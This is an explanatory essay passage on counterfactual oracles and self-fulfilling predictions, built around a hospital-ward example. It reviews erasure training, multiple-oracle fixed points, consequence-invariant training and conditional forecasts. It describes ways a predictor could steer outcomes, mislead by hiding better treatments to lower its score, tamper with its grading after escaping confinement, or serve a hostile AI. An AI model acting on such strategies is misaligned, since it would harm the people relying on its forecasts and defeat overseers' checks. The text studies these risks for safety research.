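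Unusually, the random selection happens after the model has answered. Wei Dai takes this idea from Christiano, who had proposed the same procedure for a system that predicts what a human overseer would tell it to do. Since the model cannot tell which cases will become training examples, a model that does well on those erased cases must also do well on the rest.

Random erasure keeps supplying examples of unadvised outcomes from the ward as it is now. Records from before the ward had an advisor also contain unadvised outcomes and are easier to get, but treatments and patients change, so patterns in those records may no longer hold.

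Rubi and Johannes also point out, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, that old records contain no cases in which the model's own predictions could have mattered, so training on them leaves open what the model will do once people read its predictions. Erasure, by contrast, takes its training cases from those in which people would normally have read the answer, and trains the model to predict as though they won't.

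Here, doing well on the unerased cases means giving the correct unadvised risk. The guarantee does not cover whether the forecast matches what happens after people read it, as the 26 companies showed.

### The price of withheld advice

Suppose the ward sees 10,000 patients with the same features and erases 1% of the forecasts. The developers can then score 100 of them. If the true unadvised risk is 0.42, the standard error of the death rate in those cases is

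√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

so estimates between about 0.32 and 0.52 would be unsurprising. With all 10,000 cases, the standard error would be 0.005. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 2,400 scored cases, which means erasing 24% of the forecasts or waiting for about 240,000 patients.

This much imprecision can change what the ward does. If the futility threshold is 0.5, a forecast of 0.42 keeps every patient in intensive care. But an advisor that reports the death rate in its 100 erased cases has about a 4% chance of reporting more than 0.5, which would lead the ward to withdraw care from everyone.

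The assumption that all ten thousand patients are identical is also generous. If they fell into 20 equally common types, each type would have about five scored cases, and the advisor would have to learn mostly from patients of other types.

Rare outcomes are much harder to predict. If one patient in 1,000 suffers a complication, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 scored patients will have it. To estimate that risk to within about a quarter of its value, the developers would need roughly 16 examples of the complication, which would take 16,000 scored cases drawn from 1.6 million patients. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the oracle to answer many questions within one erasure and add up the scores, which gets more from each withheld case but doesn't make the complication more common.

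Some questions remain unanswered no matter how many cases the draw erases. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, someone gives the treatment and the automatic system can measure the result. On the ward, if the clinicians give a patient intensive care, the advisor learns nothing from an erased forecast of how that patient would do without it.

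Withholding good advice also harms the patients who would have received it. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, studied this trade-off for medical risk scores. A holdout set is a group of people whose treatment the score doesn't guide, and the developers use it to update the score. A larger holdout set makes the score more accurate for everyone else but leaves more people without useful guidance. The researchers prove that the total harm can be kept from growing faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N, and they argue that in general no alternative is competitive. They demonstrated the method on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

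A simple cost model produces the same rate. Suppose each person in a holdout set of size n bears a cost c, and the imprecision of the resulting score costs everyone else d/√n. The total is about

cn + dN/√n,

which is smallest when n is proportional to N^(2/3). A health system with a thousand times as many patients would hold out a hundred times as many of them, or a tenth of the share.

This calculation assumes that the harm from withholding advice is acceptable. Researchers have randomly withheld risk scores from judges, so high stakes don't always rule it out. But a flood forecaster can hardly withhold one warning in every hundred. The operators could exempt such questions from the random selection, but its guarantee would then no longer cover them. No flood warning could become a training example, and a capable model might be able to tell which questions were exempt.

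*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a design in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model of the world that the system uses to work out its answer, so no real person loses any advice. But if nobody ever withholds a real answer, no current case can test whether the model is right about what happens when an answer goes unread.

### An honest forecast can still do harm

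The proof that 0.42 is the best answer holds for every response function, including those for which announcing 0.42 would be disastrous. Suppose the clinicians withdraw care when the forecast exceeds 0.4, rather than 0.5. If the advisor reports the unadvised risk of 0.42, they withdraw care from every patient, and 90 in 100 die instead of the 42 who would have died without an advisor.

The clinicians have made the easy mistake of reading the forecast of 0.42 as the risk with treatment, which is 0.3. The forecast is higher because it includes the 20% of cases in which the staff would have withdrawn care anyway. Those cases raise it above 0.4, the level at which the clinicians consider further treatment futile, so they now withdraw care in every case.

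An advisor that maximised its score on the observed outcome would do just as badly here. It would announce 0.9, and 90 patients in 100 would die. If the clinicians correct the threshold back to 0.5, the counterfactual oracle still reports 0.42, every patient stays in intensive care, and 30 die, whereas the score-maximising advisor still announces 0.9 and 90 die. Erasure removes the incentive to steer the outcome, but the remaining harm depends on how people use the prediction.

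Erasure also provides evidence that something is wrong, because the patients whose forecasts are erased are a random sample and can serve as a control group. With a threshold of 0.4, about 42 of the 100 patients with erased forecasts die, compared with about 8,910 (90%) of the other 9,900. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, nearly ten times the standard error. But somebody has to make the comparison, because the advisor is trained only on the erased cases, where its forecasts are as accurate as ever.

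For warnings, the outcome without advice is often the right thing to ask for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want its predictions to be self-negating. A forecast of infections if nobody responds is useful because it can prompt a response that prevents them, and policymakers don't count the forecast as a failure when the infections never occur.

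### Several advisors at once

If we erase one advisor's forecast, the person may still get advice from another. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where nobody reads its answer, but people in that world still read the other oracle's answer.

Suppose the ward has two advisors with separate 1% draws. When the first advisor's draw erases its forecast, the clinicians still read the second's in 99 cases out of 100. The first advisor therefore learns to predict almost exactly f(p₂), where p₂ is the second advisor's forecast, and the second learns to predict almost exactly f(p₁), where p₁ is the first's.

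If both advisors start from the same forecast, they follow almost the same path as a single advisor that is repeatedly retrained. They settle near 0.56 under the proportional rule, and near either 0.3 or 0.9 under the futility rule with a threshold of 0.5. The developers meant each advisor to predict the outcome without advice, but together the two arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast.

Rubi and Johannes conclude that the only equilibria are fixed points, but the rescue rule is an exception. It has no fixed point, yet one advisor's forecast can settle near 0.9 and the other's near 0.3. If the draw erases the forecast near 0.9, the clinicians read only the one near 0.3 and give no intensive care, so the risk is 0.9 and the erased forecast is nearly right. If the draw erases the forecast near 0.3 instead, they give intensive care and the risk is 0.3, so the erased forecast is again nearly right.

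This is still better than an advisor that picks the fixed point with the best score. Neither advisor's own forecast affects the cases it is scored on, so neither gains by steering the ward. Where they end up depends on the starting point. Rubi and Johannes are less reassured. They note that the two advisors together effectively search for fixed points, even though neither was meant to.

A single advisor can cause the same trouble if people ask again after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the erased question to a second oracle. The first oracle's best answer would then be the expected outcome given that its own answer was erased, when the operators want the outcome given that both were. On the ward with a threshold of 0.4, suppose the clinicians respond to an erasure by consulting a second oracle, which reports 0.42. They withdraw care, and the first oracle learns to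 forecast

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.42 ≈ 0.895,

which is very close to the self-fulfilling 0.9. Rubi and Johannes expect people to do this in practice, perhaps by rephrasing the question or splitting it into parts. Answers to related questions can also reveal what the erased answer was.

One remedy is a shared draw, so that when one advisor's forecast on a question is erased, all the others are too. In the scored cases, the person would then have no advice from any advisor. But rival companies would have to cooperate, and the person would lose all advice at once.

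It is also hard to say what counts as an advisor. Rubi and Johannes mention the flash crash, in which automated predictions influenced one another, and asset bubbles, which people can create without machines. They think avoiding the problem completely requires predictions about a world in which oracles do not and cannot exist. Nobody knows how to train for that, because no erasure can produce an example of it. Such a world might also be too unlike the real one to be informative. In their example, predicting what research people would do in a world without AI could be valuable, but predicting their policies for delaying advanced AI would not be.

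They suggest a compromise: the oracle predicts what would happen if people read the output of a much simpler system instead of its own. For instance, the ward might show clinicians a fixed figure of 0.42 in the scored cases. With a threshold of 0.5, the advisor would learn to forecast 0.3. This is no longer the unadvised outcome, but the advisor's own forecast still doesn't affect the cases used to score it. The prediction would depend heavily on which simple system is chosen, and the oracle must not influence that choice.

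### What counts as having no advice?

People who expect a forecast and don't get one are in a different position from people who never had an advisor. If the screen goes blank for one patient in a hundred, the clinicians may call a senior colleague or put off any drastic decision. Suppose they keep all such patients in intensive care. Then 30 in 100 of these patients die, and the advisor learns to report 0.3. That forecast is accurate for patients whose clinicians see a blank screen, but the death rate would be 0.42 if the same clinicians had never used an advisor.

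Erasing answers less often lets more advice through but makes each erasure more unusual. If a government is waiting for an oracle's assessment of a bank, news that the answer was erased could itself cause alarm. For routine cases, a fairly good solution is to run the advisor silently on randomly chosen patients and never lead the clinicians to expect a forecast. This doesn't work when someone has asked a question and is waiting for the reply.

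One of Armstrong's readers proposed that the oracle assume all its future answers will be erased, which would also deal with repeated questions. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a very improbable series of erasures that left the user very frustrated.

The unadvised outcome can also drift as people come to depend on the advisor. Suppose that after some years the clinicians are out of practice at judging these cases, and without a forecast they now withdraw care from half of the patients. This raises the unadvised risk from 0.42 to 0.6, even though the patients and treatments are the same. An advisor that keeps learning from erased cases will correctly raise its forecast to 0.6. Because the new forecast is above the ward's futility threshold of 0.5, the ward now withdraws care from everyone, where it used to keep everyone in intensive care. The developers could stop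 this by fixing the baseline to records from the advisor's first year, but the forecasts would then miss any real change in the patients or their treatment, which continued learning was supposed to catch.

Heitzig objects to predicting what would happen if the person asking never learned the answer, because that person knows they will read it. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the forecast describes the wrong situation. This is why Heitzig's set-valued answers are about what will happen after someone reads them.

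The objection is strongest when the reader wants to know what to expect. Suppose a founder reads that her startup would have a 40% chance of success if nobody had seen a forecast. Her investors have seen one, so she still doesn't know her actual chances. The objection is weaker when the reader wants a warning, or wants to compare options whose ranking the advice won't change.

Armstrong and O'Rourke define a question as "top answer preserving" if announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They introduced the term for a different design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of safe answers that people always read. But the term also applies to a counterfactual oracle, whose answers to such questions stay true after people read them. If asked which of the 26 companies will make the most profit, the oracle would name the first. If it announced the profit of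 25 that this company would make without advice, the actual profit would rise to 32.5, so the figure would be wrong even though the company would still be the most profitable.

### Can the advisor's score be trusted?

The proof assumes that the score reflects what really happened. On the ward this may be reasonable, since deaths are easy to record and hard to dispute. Wei Dai at first claimed that an advisor could not cheat if its output in a training case was received only by a secure system that computed a simple distance. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that any such system is a physical object in the same world as the advisor. Making the system very hard to hack is the same kind of problem as keeping the advisor confined, and the advisor may still be searching for a way around the system's security.

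Wei Dai replied that storing the output in a buffer and producing the label independently must at least be safer than grading answers after people have read them. He later noted that he had changed his mind about the original claim. A model that minimises the true distance between its forecast and the outcome behaves identically to one that minimises the number in the grading computer until they get a chance to tamper, so training alone cannot distinguish them. Even a model that cares about the true distance could reduce it by changing the outcome to match its forecast, if it could escape confinement.

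Someone other than the oracle might also take control of the score. Wei Dai's examples are an unfriendly government and a hostile AI. If the oracle predicts that such an agent will control its training signal by the time the outcome is due, it may give answers that serve that agent. Erasure doesn't help, because the oracle is rewarded only in the erased cases. It answers before the draw, so if it chooses an answer to please whoever controls the score in the erased case, people read that same answer in the other 99%. Wei Dai also raises the stranger possibility that an oracle comes to believe it is in a simulation and that the people running it will alter the signal.

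Armstrong considered a speculative version in which a hostile AI is due to appear before the outcome is known. That AI could reward the oracle for including a message that, if people read it, would lead them to build the AI sooner. This could hasten a hostile AI that was already coming but not create a new one, though he added that several cooperating oracles might create one. He suggested that operators ask questions that resolve within minutes, which leaves an outsider little time to seize the records, and shut the oracle down without a reward if a takeover seems imminent.

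These scenarios assume an oracle that can foresee them. Weaker advisors are more likely to fail through ordinary approximation error, as with the estimate from 100 cases that fell by chance on the wrong side of the threshold. Wei Dai asks whether approximation could also be dangerous in a very capable system. An oracle that has to predict human behaviour but can't do so exactly might predict something like a person with inhuman values, and its readers would then be taking that person's advice.

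The last problem on Wei Dai's list is that training may produce a model with some other aim that happens to give low losses on the erased cases. The proof identifies the answer with the highest expected reward, but it doesn't show that a trained model will seek that reward or ignore its influence on the cases people do read. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take inspiration from earlier work on counterfactual disconnection, but they try to prevent such aims from forming. Their approach is to train a predictor on a fixed dataset, with no feedback from its deployed answers.

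## Does training without feedback from deployment fix the target?

If developers train a ward's advisor only on records from before the ward had one, and never update it afterwards, nothing in its training rewards it for influencing the clinicians. But this doesn't determine which number it will give them, because what an advisor predicts is a separate question from whether its training rewards its effects on the world.

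An advisor can forecast the observed outcome without being rewarded for steering it, as happens under repeated retraining. It can also predict what would happen without its answer, yet use that answer to influence what does happen. Rubi and Johannes compare such an advisor to someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight, who knows the fight is fictional but may pick the answer that will most impress their friends.

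They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world when it chooses what to predict. They think asking an oracle about a counterfactual world makes it safer only to the extent that doing so makes it consequence-blind.

### Records that fit several targets

In the ward's old records, 42 of every 100 patients died, and no clinician had read a forecast. Three different models could fit these records equally well. The first reports the risk without advice, the second reports a risk that will be correct once clinicians have read it, and the third reports whichever number has the best expected score. When nobody reads the forecast, all three report 0.42, so their losses are identical and more records of the same kind would not distinguish them.

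They diverge once clinicians start reading the forecasts. The table uses the ward's three rules: withdraw care if the forecast is above 0.5 (futility), give intensive care only if the forecast is above 0.5 (rescue), and give intensive care with probability p (proportional).

| What the model reports | Old records | Futility | Rescue | Proportional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The risk without advice | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
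| A risk that is correct once announced | 0.42 | 0.3 or 0.9 | none exists | 0.5625 |
| The number with the best expected score | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.545 |

A risk score that takes only age, diagnosis and test results as inputs will keep outputting 0.42, because it cannot represent its readers. The ambiguity matters for models that can work out that someone will read the answer and how that person will respond. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this as one of four ways a predictor could start to exploit its influence even though no training gradient passes through the effects of its predictions.

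Another of Hudson's routes is selection by something other than gradient descent, such as economic competition. Suppose two companies sell advisors to wards that follow the futility rule. One advisor announces 0.3 and the other 0.9. A hospital that compares their accuracy in use will find Brier losses of 0.21 and 0.09, and may well buy the second, which leads to 90 deaths in 100. Neither company trained its model on deployment outcomes, but the market has still selected for steering. A model could also learn to search through possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score.

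Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect truthful reports instead. A truthful model and a score-maximising one both have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also work out which report would score best. During training, this extra step doesn't change the report, because the honest report already scores best. Training may therefore favour the simpler, truthful model. If several forecasts would come true, truthfulness doesn't determine which one the model reports, so something else must. This argument counts against the last row of the table. It doesn't help to choose between the first two rows, whose models both report their estimates truthfully and differ only in what they estimate.

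Training on old records also doesn't determine how far ahead the model looks. A model that maximises its total accuracy over all future questions would benefit from a rapid stream of easy ones, while one that minimises its total error would benefit from getting no more questions. Either could distort today's forecast to bring that about. Another model might use any later opportunity to make its earlier predictions come true. Training wouldn't reveal any of these tendencies because it offers no opportunity to act on them. Rubi told a reader that an oracle would more likely than not consider only the current question, but that no gradient pushes it to do so and there was no way to guarantee or test this.

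An experimenter could check some of this directly by describing the ward to a language model, varying the clinicians' rule and whether they will read the forecast, and comparing the answers with the table. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether language models favour self-fulfilling answers. The nearest evidence is from Hudson, who trained models in a toy environment. When models had already learned to make manipulative predictions, removing the incentive undid this more slowly and less completely than training them to compete with one another. If larger models behave similarly, withholding feedback will work better for a model that has never had it than for one that has already learned to steer outcomes.

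### An oracle that assumes it doesn't exist

Developers might try to settle the target by training an oracle to predict a world in which it doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes found that this can bring the fixed points back. When someone asks the oracle an important question, that is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer. The oracle therefore predicts that people in a world without it will build a new oracle and ask that one. The new oracle also predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, so it predicts that people will build yet another. The answers pass back up this chain until they reach a fixed point, which the original oracle reports.

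On the ward, each oracle in the chain applies the response function once more. The last one predicts the unadvised risk of 0.42. Under the futility rule, clinicians who read 0.42 continue care, which lowers the risk to 0.3, so every earlier oracle predicts 0.3. If the unadvised risk were 0.6, every earlier oracle would predict 0.9 instead. Under the rescue rule, the earlier predictions alternate between 0.9 and 0.3, so the answer depends on whether the number of imagined oracles is odd or even. Under this rule, announcing 0.9 leads to 30 deaths in 100, and announcing 0.3 leads to 90.

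An oracle that predicts the real world can run into the same regress if it accurately models the machine that advises the ward but doesn't represent that machine as itself. To predict the patient's outcome, it must predict the machine's forecast, which depends on the machine's own model of the machine, and so on. Rubi and Johannes consider this less worrying than an oracle that selects the fixed point that best serves its objective, because this oracle may not select the result to serve any objective. But nobody knows in advance which fixed point it will reach. Their compromise of substituting a much simpler system would end this regress too.

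One of their readers suggested assuming instead that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. People in that world would have no reason to build a second oracle, since it would be as useless as the first. That world would also be more like the real one than a world where oracles are impossible, but it would be just as hard to train for.

Erasure trains a model to answer questions about a situation different from its real one, which it can still understand. Developers could instead try to remove the model's knowledge that it exists, so that the false assumption becomes part of what the model believes. Rubi and Johannes think a model without this knowledge would be safer but much harder to build, because it might infer its own existence from as little as the fact that machines can make predictions.

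### Putting the target in the question

A user can state the right assumption in the query instead of hoping that training instils it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) explored this approach for models like large language models, which predict how a sequence of text or other observations will continue. If the sequence describes a hypothetical situation, the model may predict what would follow from it, provided that it generalises as intended. Hubinger and his co-authors worried especially that a model asked about the future might predict the output of another, malicious AI.

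The first full proposal for Scientist AI by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), includes the same idea. A user could ask for the probability of an event assuming that the system's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. On the ward, the query would be "the risk of death if the forecast is deleted before anyone reads it", and the right answer would be 0.42. A second copy of the system could then check whether showing this answer to people would cause harm, without changing the answer.

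This works only if the hypothetical is consistent with what the system has learned. The probability of death given some condition is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the condition. If the training data give the condition zero probability, the calculation becomes 0/0 and any answer satisfies the training objective. A deleted forecast is an ordinary event, so it causes no difficulty, but the condition "no machine can make predictions" conflicts with much of what the system has learned.

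Bengio and colleagues wanted each query to have exactly one valid answer, because a system with several could influence events by choosing among them. Their 2025 proposal relies on a fixed dataset and consistent questions to make the answer unique. The system also keeps no memory between queries, so it cannot build up a picture of its situation. But if clinicians on the futility ward will read the reply, a consistent question such as "what is this patient's risk?" still has two correct answers. Bengio and colleagues recognise this possibility, and their main defence is to ask about a world where the reply has no effect. The system then does not forecast what will happen after someone reads the reply.

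### Consequence-invariant training

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues separate the forecast from the decision to announce it. A predictor, Q, learns from a fixed dataset, and other code decides what to release. The dataset distinguishes facts from claims people have made, so that Q does not simply learn to imitate human forecasters. Training moves Q towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad initial set of beliefs on the data.

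The central restriction is that no part of training may favour a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences have occurred or the developers merely predict or want them. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes subtler feedback, such as saving several versions of a model and keeping the one that is most accurate in use. The hospital's choice between two vendors would break this rule if it determined which model the developers kept.

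The formal version relies on symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the predictor that results from relabelling Q's questions in the same way. Training is consequence-invariant if

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) is the probability that one step of training turns the predictor Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ. The training loss must also be the same for Q and σQ. Suppose that a loss favoured one of two equally accurate predictors because deploying it makes a future coin toss land heads. If we swapped the labels "heads" and "tails", the same loss would have to favour the other predictor, which contradicts the symmetry.

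Their toy example shows why accuracy alone would not be enough. A counter moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever chance the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in this range is accurate. A predictor could drive the counter towards +10, with every forecast accurate, by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

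Left and right are mirror images in this world, so a symmetric predictor would have to lean in opposite directions at +5 and −5. The predictor that aims for +10 leans right at both, so symmetry rules it out. But symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry requirement also applies to the training process, not to the trained predictor, which may still make lopsided errors.

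Developers may add records from after deployment to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it. Each training run then satisfies the rule, but the sequence of runs resembles the repeated retraining that settled at 0.3 or 0.9 on the futility ward. If the new records include the forecast that the clinicians read, a predictor can learn that patients died after a forecast of 0.9 because the ward withdrew care. Without that information, it may learn only that these patients usually die.

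Excluding all such data would also have a drawback. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case it considers, people's reactions make the predictions look right in the sample but turn out wrong in the wider population. But the paper also finds that retraining on data distorted by earlier predictions can improve guarantees on how well a model generalises.

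### Choosing which forecast to announce

A predictor trained in this way can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues require it to answer questions of the form

Q(death | x, do(announce q)),

where "do" means that someone sets the announcement to q from outside, whatever the predictor would have said. Training must not pass any signal back from the effects of the announcement to the predictor. On the futility ward, a good predictor answers 0.3 for an announcement of 0.3, 0.9 for an announcement of 0.9, and 0.42 for no announcement. Each of these questions has one answer. Consequence-invariant training therefore leaves the target open, and whoever writes the query chooses it.

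To announce a single forecast, the surrounding code, which they call the scaffold, looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(death | x, do(announce q)).

This is performative consistency, which means the predictor still gives the same number after taking the announcement into account. It is the fixed-point condition with the predictor's estimate in place of the true response function, so a consistent forecast can be far from the true risk. Suppose the predictor has seen no records of how this ward reacts to forecasts and thinks the futility and rescue rules are equally likely. For any announcement, it expects a risk halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, so the only consistent forecast is 0.6. If the ward follows the futility rule, it responds to a forecast of 0.6 by withdrawing care from everyone, and 90 patients in 100 die.

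Bengio and colleagues propose to train the predictor on such reactions by creating small situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. They also assume that any causal mechanism at work in the future already operated in the past. Neither the added data nor the assumption guarantees that the predictor will correctly predict how a particular ward responds.

If several forecasts are consistent, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. These may include how closely a forecast meets the consistency condition, or the predicted probability of a harm the designers specified. On the futility ward, 0.3 and 0.9 both meet the condition exactly, so the choice depends on the harm criterion. The scaffold announces 0.3 if the specified harm is a patient's death, and 0.9 if it is prolonging futile treatment.

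The whole system then steers the ward, but by a rule that people can read. Rubi and Johannes had hoped to avoid this choice altogether, because picking the better future for humanity raises the same alignment problem as building an AI that acts. Bengio and colleagues agree that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve that problem. They think an imperfect definition is enough here, because it affects only what the scaffold releases, not how the predictor is trained.

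When no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can announce the one with the smallest gap between the announced risk and the true risk that results. Under the rescue rule, announcing 0.5 leads to a true risk of 0.9, a gap of 0.4, while announcing 0.51 leads to a true risk of 0.3, a gap of 0.21. The scaffold therefore announces a number just above 0.5, and 30 patients in 100 die. The smallest gap coincides with the lower death rate here only by luck. If the risks were 0.1 with intensive care and 0.7 without it, the smallest gap would be at 0.5, so the ward would give no intensive care and 70 patients in 100 would die instead of 10.

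Before release, a guardrail also compares the predicted odds of the specified harm if the scaffold announces the forecast with the odds if it announces nothing. It withholds the forecast if announcing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more. If the harm is death, announcing 0.9 on the futility ward raises the log-odds from −0.32 to 2.20, an increase of about 2.5, while announcing 0.3 lowers them. A guardrail with any threshold up to 2.5 would block the first announcement and allow the second. It would also block the honest forecast of 0.42 on the ward that withdraws care above 0.4, where that forecast does so much damage.

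All this assumes that silence is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence is itself risky, such as withholding a flood warning, need a separate analysis.

### What the safety bound assumes

Even if nothing in training rewards steering, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above an acceptable limit, compared with never announcing anything. They prove that at every step of training

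P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar losses, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that R and C are both small.

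The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users severely, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them as safe. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A single tendency to rate flattering replies as harmless could produce thousands of these errors. The appendix allows for a similar possibility, that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

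The argument for a small C is that training never receives a signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Consequence-invariance makes a small C plausible but doesn't imply it, because danger could still correlate by accident with something that training favours. The paper therefore assumes a limit on C. It doesn't settle exactly how the formal symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences, and it says the symmetry is hard to verify from a model's behaviour. Nobody can compute R or C directly. Testers could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

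The ideal posterior must also be safe behind the guardrail. Checking each forecast separately doesn't establish this, because many small increases in risk can add up. The bound covers only one predictor at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem of two advisors that predict each other's effects. It measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, which may be wrong if the data are poor. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, including the forecast of 0.6 that leads the futility ward to withdraw care from everyone.

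## Can the advisor forecast the result of each available decision instead?

The predictor that announced 0.6 to the futility ward had the patient's correct risk under each treatment, but it didn't have the clinicians' response to a single number. If it had announced both risks, 0.3 with intensive care and 0.9 without, it wouldn't have needed to predict that response.

With action-conditional forecasts, the advisor no longer has to search for a fixed point. But the ward can check only the forecast for the treatment it chooses, which gives an advisor that maximises its score a new way to mislead.

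### How conditioning removes the influence

On the ward, a forecast can change a patient's risk only by changing the treatment. Among patients who get intensive care, 30 in 100 die whether the clinicians read 0.1, 0.9 or nothing. Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance. If do(r) stands for announcing advice r, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | A = a, do(r)) = P(Y = 1 | A = a)

for every decision a and all advice r. The right-hand side doesn't contain r, so each decision has exactly one correct forecast, and announcing it can't make it wrong.

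In their Covid-19 example, no single forecast could be correct, because a high one prompted social distancing that always worked. Let A be 1 if policymakers impose distancing and Y be 1 if many infections follow, so that Y = 1 − A. A conditional forecaster can give many infections a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Policymakers impose distancing because its predicted probability is lower, and few infections follow, as forecast. Conditional forecasts also work for the ward's rescue rule, which had no correct single forecast either. If clinicians see a risk of death of 0.3 with intensive care and 0.9 without it, and choose the lower risk, 30 patients in 100 will die, as forecast.

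Nobody in the example finds out what would have happened without distancing. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards for a conditional forecast. It is observationally correct if it is right for every decision that people might take after reading it, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the decisions they will certainly not take.

Forecast-invariance fails if the advice can affect the outcome by a route other than the decision. People who see a forecast of many infections may stay at home even if the government orders nothing, and the forecast for "no distancing" then turns out too high. On the ward, staff who read a risk of 0.6 for a patient in intensive care might become discouraged and check on the patient less often. If this raises the true risk to 0.6, while a forecast of 0.3 leaves it at 0.3, the ward again has two self-fulfilling forecasts, this time for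 a single treatment. If a high forecast makes the staff more watchful instead, there may be no correct forecast for that treatment. Boeken and colleagues prove that whenever such a route exists, some possible response to the advice leaves no correct conditional forecast. They concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

One remedy is to describe the decisions in more detail. The advisor could give separate forecasts for intensive care with checks every hour and with checks every four hours, so that effort becomes part of the decision. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. The advisor can still influence the choice of dish. For example, if it predicts a disappointing meal, the diner orders something cheap. More detailed descriptions leave less room for this influence, but the list of decisions soon becomes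 very long.

Forecasters can also shorten the horizon. Boeken and colleagues cite Bracher and colleagues, who forecast Covid-19 in Germany and Poland over periods too short for new public-health measures to affect the numbers much.

### Why the score can reward hiding the better treatment

From here on, we assume that forecast-invariance holds and that the clinicians always choose the treatment with the lower stated risk. An honest advisor reports a risk of 0.3 with intensive care and 0.9 without it. The clinicians give intensive care, and the advisor's expected Brier loss is 0.21, the same as for a single forecast of 0.3.

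Suppose the advisor reports a 0.95 chance of death with intensive care and 0.9 without. The clinicians withdraw intensive care, 90 patients in 100 die, and the expected loss falls to 0.09. The false forecast of 0.95 does not add to the loss, because no patient receives intensive care.

As with a single forecast, the advisor gains by making the outcome more predictable, and the ward's records show no error. Whether it gains by lying depends on which treatment has the more predictable result. If the risk under intensive care is 0.3, the lie lowers the advisor's loss only when the risk without care is above 0.7. If the risk without care were 0.6, withdrawing care would give a loss of 0.24, and the advisor would do better to be honest.

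Computer scientists Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. In their example, which Hudson retells, a decision-maker who wants success chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds a quarter of the time. A forecaster who gives the better option only a 20% chance steers the decision-maker to the worse one and raises their own expected logarithmic score from −0.69 to −0.56.

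They proved that switching to another scoring rule doesn't help if the rule is symmetric, meaning that swapping the outcome labels leaves the scores unchanged. If the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric rule can guarantee both that the decision-maker takes the truly best option and that the forecast for it is honest. A symmetric rule gives the same score for correctly announcing a 90% risk of death as for correctly announcing a 90% chance of survival, even though the difference matters greatly to the clinicians.

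Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for people who use forecasts in other ways, in which case the advisor may misreport even the risk under the treatment that the patient receives. Suppose ward policy is to withdraw intensive care if the stated risk without it is at most 0.85, and to continue it otherwise. If the advisor forecasts honestly, the clinicians continue care and the advisor's loss is 0.21. If it understates the risk without care as 0.85, they withdraw care and the loss falls to 0.05² + 0.09 = 0.0925.

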